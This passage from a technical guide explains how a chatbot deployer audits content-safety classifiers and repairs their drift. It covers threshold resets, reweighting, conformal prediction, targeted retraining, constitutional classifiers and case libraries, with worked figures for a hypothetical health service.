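If a model wrongly marks one allowed message in a thousand, using its labels at full weight makes the estimate worse than ignoring them would. The last column multiplies the model's labels by a number $\lambda$ in both terms of the formula. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate stays right on average for any fixed $\lambda$, even if the model is biased. Setting $\lambda$ to 0 uses only the human labels. *PPI++* (2023) presents a method for choosing $\lambda$ automatically. For the model in the last row, the best $\lambda$ is about 0.43.

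The basic method requires the human-labelled messages to come from the same traffic as the rest. If reviewers labelled May's messages and the model labels June's, the correction adjusts for the mistakes the model made in May. The deployer also can't use the audit labels to tune the model or its prompt, because the model would then look more accurate on those messages than it is elsewhere. The method treats the reviewers' labels as correct, so any mistake they share will bias the result.

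### Appeals, reports and blocked messages

Appeals and user reports cost much less than an audit, but a deployer can't weight them because it doesn't know how likely each mistake is to be appealed or reported. Suppose the classifier wrongly blocks 2,000 pasted hospital letters and 4,000 questions about overdoses. If users appeal 5% of the blocked letters and 0.5% of the blocked questions, the deployer receives 100 appeals about letters and 20 about overdoses. It would probably fix the letters first, even though the classifier wrongly blocks twice as many overdose questions.

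User reports reveal only the misses that someone sees and objects to. Dobi and colleagues point out that some users don't report violating content because they were looking for it, and found that the prevalence of such content at Pinterest correlated only weakly with confirmed reports. With a private chatbot, often only the user sees the reply, so nobody else can report it.

Counts of what a platform removes similarly leave out what it misses. Meta's *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (2021) reports that the share of removed hate speech that its systems found before anyone reported it rose from 23.6% to over 97%. Meta cautioned that this rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing". The rate is calculated only from removed posts, so it would be the same however many posts the platform missed.

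Reviewers also have less evidence for labelling blocked messages than for messages that got through. When the classifier blocks a question about a lethal dose, the user never sends the next message, which might have explained why they asked. Reviewers may therefore wrongly agree with the block, and retraining on their labels could reinforce the classifier's false flags.

Meta publishes results from random samples of both removals and views. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that reviewers measure precision by relabelling a sample of removed content, sometimes with two people per item and a third to settle disagreements. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* for the first half of 2026 gives a precision of around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, covering removals by both human moderators and classifiers. For misses, Meta samples views to estimate prevalence, the share of views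 that are of violating content. Violent and graphic content made up 0.20% to 0.21% of views on Facebook in the second quarter. Recall can't be calculated from precision and prevalence alone, because precision is based on pieces of content and prevalence on views.

Overall precision can be high even when precision for a rare kind of harm is much lower. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) explains that the company removes hundreds of millions of items a quarter for spam but fewer than 10 million for violence and incitement, so it measures precision separately for each. If 92% of 300 million spam removals were correct but only 60% of 8 million violence removals were, overall precision would be 91%.

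### When reviewers disagree or change

Reviewers often disagree about borderline messages, as annotators do when they label training data. An audit can show how much this matters by estimating recall with and without the disputed messages. If reviewers agree on only six of the ten misses in the health service's uniform sample, estimated recall is 90% if the other four count as misses and 94% if they don't. Having more people review each message also makes the labels more accurate. At Pinterest, the majority label from three reviewers had an F1 about three points higher than a single reviewer's label, measured against experts' labels.

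A change in the reviewers is harder to notice because it looks like a change in the classifier. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) records that the prevalence of adult nudity on Instagram "appeared to increase", from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, after the company changed its reviewers' training and workflows. It also announced that AI tools would help measure prevalence in later reports. In the next report, the measured prevalence of nudity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%. Meta attributes the fall to language models that improved enforcement, which is plausible, but the new measurement method could explain part of it.

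Reviewers' accuracy can also change within a day. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, whose share of healthy cases correctly cleared fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. They also found nine image annotators who passed attention checks but lost more than 10 points of accuracy between the first and second halves of a session. These nine were selected cases, so they don't show how common such declines are, but a deployer can easily guard against the problem by shuffling the audit sample so that tired reviewers don't label all of one stratum.

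A deployer can separate the reviewers' drift from the classifier's by keeping a fixed set of expert-labelled messages, mixing them unmarked into the reviewers' work, and running the classifier on them too. Tian, Paine and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest*, describe a similar check for a language model that labels content. They rerun the model on an unchanged set to find technical faults, and test it on newly added items to see whether it handles new content.

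| Reviewers on the reference messages | Classifier on the reference messages | Likely reason for a rise in measured errors |
|---|---|---|
| Same answers | Same decisions | Live traffic has changed |
| Different answers | Same decisions | The reviewers have drifted |
| Same answers | Different decisions | The classifier or its software has changed |

After a policy revision, experts have to relabel the reference messages before anyone can use this table. Tian and colleagues keep both sets of labels so staff can see which messages the revision affected.

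Reference messages detect large changes in reviewers' labelling better than small ones. If reviewers started to mark one allowed message in a thousand as violating, the classifier's recall would appear to fall from 90% to 82%. To rule out an error rate that high with 95% confidence, the reviewers would have to label about 3,000 clearly allowed reference messages without a mistake. Having an expert reread every apparent miss takes much less work, since a uniform sample of 10,000 messages would contain about 20.

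## Correcting a classifier that has drifted

An audit can show that a classifier has started making more errors, but the right repair depends on what changed. If a surge of requests for one sedative lowers the recall of the health service's classifier, a lower threshold would catch more of these requests, but it would also flag more harmless messages on every other subject. Training the classifier on a few hundred labelled requests for the sedative would address the cause.

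| What changed | Repair | What the repair needs | New errors it can cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence alone | Reset the threshold | An estimate of the new prevalence | A bad trade-off, if the messages have changed too |
| The mix of familiar messages | Reweight old labelled messages | Recent messages, without labels | Results that depend on a handful of old messages |
| New kinds of message | Label recent messages and retrain | Hundreds or thousands of new labels | Lost accuracy on older kinds of message |
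| The meaning of a message, or the policy | Relabel examples or stored cases, or edit the policy text | A decision on the new rule, and labels to test it | Old decisions that survive in examples nobody relabelled |
| The model or software that feeds the classifier | Refit the classifier, or restore the old settings | Stored labelled messages | A threshold that doesn't suit the new scores |

### Resetting the threshold

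When only prevalence has changed, the deployer can correct every score for the new prior odds or, equivalently, move the threshold. The health service blocks messages with at least a 20% chance of violating the policy, because it considers a miss four times as bad as a false flag. If prevalence doubles from 1% to 2%, the odds of a violation roughly double for every message. A message scored at 0.11 now has a 20% chance of violating the policy, so the service should lower its threshold from 0.20 to 0.11. Changing the threshold takes minutes and is easy to reverse.

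A new threshold can also be a reasonable stopgap for a problem it doesn't fix. After the television drama, the classifier wrongly flagged 39,600 of 99,000 drug-safety questions a day. Suppose a higher threshold cuts that to 9,900 but lowers recall from 90% to 70%. Each day, the service avoids 29,700 false flags but makes 2,000 more misses, which it considers as bad as 8,000 false flags. That is a good trade for the week or two that retraining takes, but not permanently if retraining could remove the false flags without the extra misses.

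### Reweighting old labels

Covariate shift often brings more of something the deployer has already labelled. The deployer can then reuse its old labels by giving each old message $x$ the weight

$$w(x) = \frac{Q'(x)}{Q(x)}$$

which is how many times more common such messages are in the new traffic $Q'$ than in the old traffic $Q$. Drug-safety questions grew from 2% to 10% of harmless messages, so each old one gets a weight of 5, and every other harmless message gets about 0.92. Suppose an old test set has 1,000 harmless messages, and the classifier wrongly flagged eight of its 20 drug-safety questions and two of the rest. The weighted false positive rate is

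$$\frac{8 \times 5 + 2 \times 0.92}{1{,}000} \approx 4.2\%$$

which matches the rate after the drama. The deployer can use the same weights to choose a new threshold or to retrain the classifier.

Reweighting adds no information about the messages it counts more heavily. Eight errors out of 20 are compatible with a true rate from 19% to 64%, so the new false positive rate could be between about 2% and 7%. If the old sample contains no messages of some new kind, reweighting can't account for them.

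A deployer usually has to estimate the weights, which it can do by training a simple classifier to tell recent messages from old ones. If the two samples are the same size and this classifier gives an old message a probability $p$ of being recent, the message's weight is $p/(1-p)$.

*Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much reweighting can recover, using CLINC150, a dataset of requests to chatbots rather than safety traffic. The classifier had to identify what each request was for and abstained when it wasn't confident enough. The target was 90% accuracy on the requests it decided.

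The researchers created a prior shift by raising the share of out-of-scope requests, which match none of the classifier's categories, to 30%. With an outdated threshold, the classifier was right on only 75.3% of the requests it decided. Exact weights raised this to 93.5%, but the classifier then decided only 45.5% of requests. With estimated weights, it decided 68.7% of requests and was right on 86.7% of those, short of the target. Deployers should expect something closer to the result with estimated weights, since the researchers knew the exact weights only because they had created the shift.

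If the health service's classifier abstained at that rate, deciding 45.5% of messages, it would leave 545,000 a day undecided. Reviewers would need about 9,000 hours to read them, so the service would have to send most of them to a slower model instead.

Priye and colleagues then kept the requests the same and turned some of the classifier's confident correct answers into errors, which resembles concept shift. Because the mix of requests hadn't changed, every weight was 1 and reweighting changed nothing. At a severity of 5%, fresh labels restored the classifier's accuracy to 91.3%, and it decided 51.7% of requests. At 10%, even fresh labels produced no threshold that passed the test for the 90% target, so the classifier abstained on every request.

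The deployer also needs enough fresh labels to show that a repaired classifier meets its target. Suppose the target is again 90%, the true error rate among decided items is 5%, and the deployer accepts a 5% risk of approving a classifier that falls short. By the researchers' calculation, the deployer needs 179 labelled items for an 80% chance of passing the test. To approve fifty categories at once, it needs 450 items in each. If the true error rate is 9%, that rises to 13,407 in each. A deployer that wants separate guarantees for many rules should therefore choose thresholds at which the classifier comfortably exceeds its target.

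### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* is a method for deciding when to abstain. It gives each message a set of possible labels instead of a single label. Leong used a standard version, which works as follows:

1. Take $n$ labelled messages that the classifier did not train on. For each, compute $a_i$, which is 1 minus the probability the classifier gave to the correct label.
2. Sort these values and let $\hat{q}$ be the one in position $\lceil (1-\varepsilon)(n+1) \rceil$, where $\varepsilon$ is the tolerated error. With 300 messages and a tolerance of 10%, it is the 271st smallest.
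3. For a new message, include every label to which the classifier gives a probability of at least $1-\hat{q}$.
4. Decide the message automatically if the set contains exactly one label. Otherwise, abstain.

Suppose $\hat{q}$ is 0.7, so a label needs a probability of at least 0.3. A message that scores 0.1 gets only the label "allowed", and the classifier passes it. A message that scores 0.4 gets both labels and goes to a reviewer.

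If the new messages come from the same traffic as the labelled ones, the true label lies in the set at least 90% of the time on average. This share is the conformal coverage, and it can be high even when the classifier is unhelpful. A set with both labels always contains the true one, so a classifier that abstained on everything would have a conformal coverage of 100%. On the health service's traffic, a classifier that gave every message only the label "allowed" would have a conformal coverage of 99% and miss every violation. A deployer can guard against both problems by measuring the decided share, and by measuring conformal coverage separately for violating and allowed messages.

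The guarantee fails when traffic changes. The weighted form tries to restore it by giving each labelled message its weight $w_i$ from the previous section, so $\hat{q}$ becomes the smallest value $q$ for which

$$\sum_{i:\,a_i \le q} w_i \;\ge\; (1-\varepsilon)\Big(\sum_{j} w_j + w_{\text{new}}\Big)$$

where $w_{\text{new}}$ is the weight of the message being judged. If messages like the new ones had high values of $a_i$, they now count for more, $\hat{q}$ rises, and the sets get larger.

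### Leong's test of the weighted form

Leong tested this repair on the same four classifiers used with the drift monitor, with a target conformal coverage of 0.90. On public jailbreak prompts, coverage without weights fell from 0.89 to 0.54 for Llama Guard and from 0.915 to 0.69 for ShieldGemma.

Weighting did little for three of the four classifiers. The model that estimated the weights separated old messages from new ones perfectly, so it gave every old message a near-zero probability of being new. Leong's software sets a minimum weight of 0.1, and all 300 labelled messages received it, so the weights did not distinguish the old messages that most resembled the new traffic.

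Coverage still rose slightly in most of these cases, partly because of how the formula weights the new message. The 300 labelled messages' weights add up to 30, and Leong fixed the new message's weight at 1, so the cut-off had to include $0.9 \times 31 = 27.9$ of the 30. That is 93% of the labelled messages' weight instead of about 90%, which makes every set slightly more inclusive, whatever the shift.

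The weights worked better for DeBERTa, the fourth classifier. They raised its coverage from 0.395 to 0.785 on paraphrased prompts, but by only 0.02 on prompts with machine-generated suffixes.

Leong then reduced the embeddings to 32 dimensions, keeping the directions in which they varied most. The estimator could no longer separate the two groups perfectly, and the weights became informative. On the jailbreak prompts, coverage rose from 0.555 to 0.885 for Llama Guard and from 0.690 to 0.895 for ShieldGemma. ShieldGemma's weights became uninformative again at 64 dimensions, and both classifiers' weights were uninformative at 128. Leong did not repeat the coverage test on the other shifts.

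These gains are weaker evidence than they appear. Every labelled message before the shift was harmless and every message after it counted as harmful, so the labels changed along with the inputs. Weights that describe only a change in inputs can't properly correct for that. Conformal coverage after the shift was the share of harmful messages whose prediction set included "violating". Larger sets automatically raise that share, and Leong did not measure the size of the sets or how often the classifiers abstained. A coverage of 0.885 could mean that Llama Guard recognised most of the harmful prompts or that it sent most of them to a reviewer.

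The diagnosis of the weights is more useful. Leong also split Text-Moderation's ordinary traffic at random into two groups, with no shift between them. The estimator labelled 94% of its own training messages correctly, but its AUC on held-out messages was 0.53, close to guessing. It had memorised the examples, which is easy with only 500 of them and 768 coordinates for each. A deployer should therefore test its estimator this way before using the weights. An AUC near 0.5 means that the apparent difference between the old and new messages is due to chance. If the AUC is near 1, the old messages barely resemble the new ones, so the deployer needs new labels.

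### Choosing examples for retraining

*Active learning* methods choose which messages people should label, most often those the classifier is least sure about, because it can learn the most from them. If reviewers can label 1,000 messages, a sample with scores near the threshold will contain many more informative cases than a random sample.

Uncertainty sampling misses the classifier's confident mistakes. If users adopt a new nickname for a sedative and the classifier scores their requests at 0.01, the method never selects them. The deployer should reserve part of its labeling budget for random messages and for those that look most unlike older traffic. The deployer also needs examples of messages the classifier wrongly flags. Such examples greatly improved Zhang and Ren's self-harm detector.

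DriftGuard, the framework of Xin and colleagues, combines a set of monitors with a rule for choosing examples. The monitors track changes in overall wording, attacks on identity groups, the classifier's uncertainty, the toxicity it predicts, and the share of comments that are toxic but missed. If any one of them passes its limit, DriftGuard updates the classifier on 800 recent examples:

- 280 toxic comments with the lowest toxicity scores
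- 200 toxic comments about identity groups that the classifier is likely to miss
- 200 harmless comments with the highest toxicity scores
- 120 comments on which the classifier is least certain

The update uses *LoRA*, which freezes the original model and trains small matrices added to it. Retraining this way takes little compute, but choosing the examples takes a lot of labelling, because DriftGuard needs the true label of every candidate to find the toxic comments with low scores. In one experiment, it picked from 1,500 labelled comments and used another 1,500 to set the threshold, so an update on 800 comments required labelling 3,000.

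Xin and colleagues tested DriftGuard on later comments from Civil Comments, a public collection of reader comments, and on DynaHate, a collection of hate speech that people wrote to be difficult to classify. The classifier tested on DynaHate had been trained on a different dataset. On Civil Comments, the monitor for overall wording stayed at 0.08, below its limit of 0.30, while the monitors for attacks on identity groups and for missed toxic comments both passed their limits. On DynaHate, the wording monitor reached 0.28, so a limit of 0.25 would have raised the alarm. In both tests, the monitor for missed comments used true labels, which a live service would have to wait for reviewers to supply.

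The last column of the table follows from the recall, accuracy and share of missed comments that the study reports.

| Test data | Classifier | Recall | Accuracy | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | No update | 84.5% | 81.5% | 22% |
| Civil Comments | DriftGuard | 87.8% | 83.3% | 21% |
| DynaHate | No update | 71.1% | 55.7% | 63% |
| DynaHate | DriftGuard | 85.2% | 60.1% | 71% |

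On Civil Comments, the update raised recall modestly without adding false positives. On DynaHate it raised both, and the updated classifier wrongly flagged 71% of harmless comments. Much of the recall gain on DynaHate may come from the threshold. The researchers set the updated classifier's threshold on DynaHate comments, aiming for 85% recall, but set the original classifier's threshold on its old data. Resetting the original classifier's threshold on the new data might have achieved nearly the same recall without retraining, but the study doesn't include that comparison.

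The researchers also conclude that their selection works better than 800 random examples balanced between toxic and harmless. But the published figures imply that about half of the Civil Comments test items were toxic in the DriftGuard result and only a third in the random-selection result. The two results can't come from the same test set, so comparing them gives poor evidence about which examples to choose.

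### Forgetting and tests before release

A classifier that trains only on new examples can lose accuracy on older ones, which researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*. Suppose an update lowers the false positive rate on drug-safety questions from 40% to 10%, which removes 29,700 false flags a day. If it also raises the rate on the other 891,000 harmless messages from 0.2% to 1%, it adds about 7,100. Total false flags still fall, so the update looks like a success, but people who ask about other harmless topics, such as sleep or diet, get blocked five times as often.

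Mixing older labelled messages into the training data reduces the risk of forgetting. LoRA doesn't remove this risk, because the added matrices also change the model's output on old messages. Xin and colleagues report accuracy only on the shifted data, so their study doesn't measure forgetting.

Hard examples also distort the classifier's scores. At least 60% of DriftGuard's intended mix is toxic, so the deployer has to recalibrate the updated classifier for live traffic and choose a new threshold.

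Before release, the deployer should test the new classifier on a recent audit sample not used in training and on older messages labeled under the current policy. It should compare the results topic by topic, since an average can hide worse performance on sleep and diet questions. It can then run the classifier on live traffic and record its decisions without acting on them, which is called *shadow deployment*. This measures how many messages the classifier would flag, but not how users would react to being blocked.

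Retraining is simpler when the model behind a probe has changed but the policy hasn't. The old labels are still correct, so the deployer only has to run the stored messages through the updated model, retrain the probe on the new activations, as Duan did, and reset its threshold.

### Regenerating training data from an edited policy

After a policy change, old labels are wrong wherever the new rule applies, and finding them all is difficult. Anthropic developed *constitutional classifiers* to protect its Claude models, and avoids this search by generating their training data from a written policy (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025, *Constitutional Classifiers*). The policy, or constitution, lists prohibited and permitted kinds of content. A language model writes requests and responses for each kind, and software translates and rephrases them for variety. The developers add a large pool of ordinary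 harmless text and fine-tune a classifier on the combined data. To change the policy, they edit the list, generate new data and retrain.

The health service could move "getting naloxone without a prescription" from the prohibited list to the permitted one. The language model would then write thousands of permitted questions on the subject, including some that don't name the drug, to train the constitutional classifier. A policy-conditioned classifier would need only the edit, but it has to process the policy with every message, whereas a constitutional classifier learns the policy during training.

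The permitted list is as important as the prohibited one. Sharma and colleagues found it essential for limiting needless refusals. *HaloGuard 1.0* also starts from a constitution. Of its about 1.26 million training prompts, 47.9% are harmless but close to the edge of a rule, 35.0% are harmful, and 17.2% are ordinary harmless prompts.

The first constitutional classifiers raised refusals on live Claude traffic by 0.38 percentage points and increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%. The rise in refusals was not statistically significant, according to Anthropic's summary of the work, *constitutional classifiers*. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a later system in which a probe on the chatbot's internal activations screens every conversation and passes suspicious ones to a stronger check. In shadow deployment, this system flagged 0.05%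 of live traffic. It adds about 1% to compute, according to Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers*.

On a million messages a day, 0.38% is 3,800 messages and 0.05% is 500. The comparison is rough, because the first figure is the difference in refusals with and without the classifiers, and the second is the share of traffic flagged. Neither figure separates wrong flags from right ones. Both systems also enforce a narrow policy on weapons of mass destruction, and few ordinary messages come close to that subject. Many of the health service's ordinary messages are close to what its policy prohibits, so it should expect many more false flags.

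These results show that classifiers trained on generated data can run on live traffic with tolerable drawbacks. They don't show how faithfully a classifier follows an edit to its constitution. Sharma and colleagues changed both the constitution and the underlying model between their prototype and improved classifiers, so we can't tell how much of the difference in behaviour came from the new constitution. The generated examples also reflect how one language model interprets the policy. If that model writes only polite, well-spelled questions about naloxone, the new classifier may still block one written in a panic.

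### Changing stored cases instead of the model

A *case library* keeps the policy in a collection of past decisions. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CaseLaw*, built one for Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social platform. A language model turns each new post into a short structured description of its main claim, topic, type of expression and most suspicious phrases. The system converts the description into an embedding and retrieves the 16 most similar cases. Each case votes for its own label only if the post meets that case's minimum similarity, which is stricter for cases whose harm is implicit. The post gets the label with the most votes, or goes to a human reviewer if no case qualifies.

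When the policy changes, staff relabel the affected cases without changing any model. The new rule applies from the next post onward, and a reviewer can see which cases led to a decision.

Lu and colleagues tested this on 50,000 posts about hostility between men and women, which expert moderators had sorted into four levels of risk. A policy revision with new exemptions changed the labels of 10,000 posts. The table gives averages over the four levels.

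| System | Precision before | Recall before | Precision after | Recall after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaseLaw | 84.6% | 83.9% | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Fine-tuned model | 77.2% | 76.6% | 65.1% | 65.6% |

CaseLaw lost less than two points, so relabelling the library clearly worked. The comparison with fine-tuning is less informative because the fine-tuned model was probably still applying the old policy, while CaseLaw had revised labels. If a fifth of the labels change and nobody updates a classifier with 76.6% recall, its recall should fall to roughly 63%, close to the 65.6% in the table. If the changed posts were spread evenly, about 8,000 of the 40,000 training posts had new labels, and a model retrained with the new labels might have recovered too.

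Most of the effort in this method goes into those labels. Suppose the health service has 40 stored cases about naloxone and staff relabel the 25 that use the word. The other 15 still have labels based on the old rule, and they may make up most of the nearest cases to a message about "the overdose spray", so the classifier may still apply the old rule to it. Staff can look for such cases by retrieving the neighbours of every case they relabel. Lu and colleagues also warn against storing many more cases of one label than another, and against filling a library with near-identical cases, because a labelling error repeated across them can outvote all the other cases.

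A library can't enforce a distinction that its embeddings don't capture. If the service permits naloxone questions in one country and prohibits them in another, identical questions from the two countries have the same neighbours, so relabelling can't give them different classifications. The service would have to add the user's country to the description or keep a separate library for each country.

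### Combining repairs

A deployer can often use a fast repair while it prepares a slower one. On the day the naloxone rule changes, the health service could edit the policy text given to a policy-conditioned classifier, and have that classifier recheck every message the ordinary classifier flags. This would clear most of the 1,800 naloxone questions that the ordinary classifier wrongly flags each day, but would require a second check on about 19,000 messages. The service could then take its time retraining the ordinary classifier. The same arrangement wouldn't help enforce the ban on questions about foreign pharmacies, because the ordinary classifier doesn't flag those questions and they would never reach the second check.

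Two sound repairs can also interfere with each other. Suppose prevalence doubles to 2%, and the service lowers its threshold from 0.20 to 0.11. A month later, it retrains the classifier on recent traffic and calibrates the new scores at the 2% prevalence. These scores already account for the extra violations, so keeping the threshold at 0.11 corrects for them twice. The service would block messages with as little as an 11% chance of violating the policy until someone set the threshold back to 0.20.
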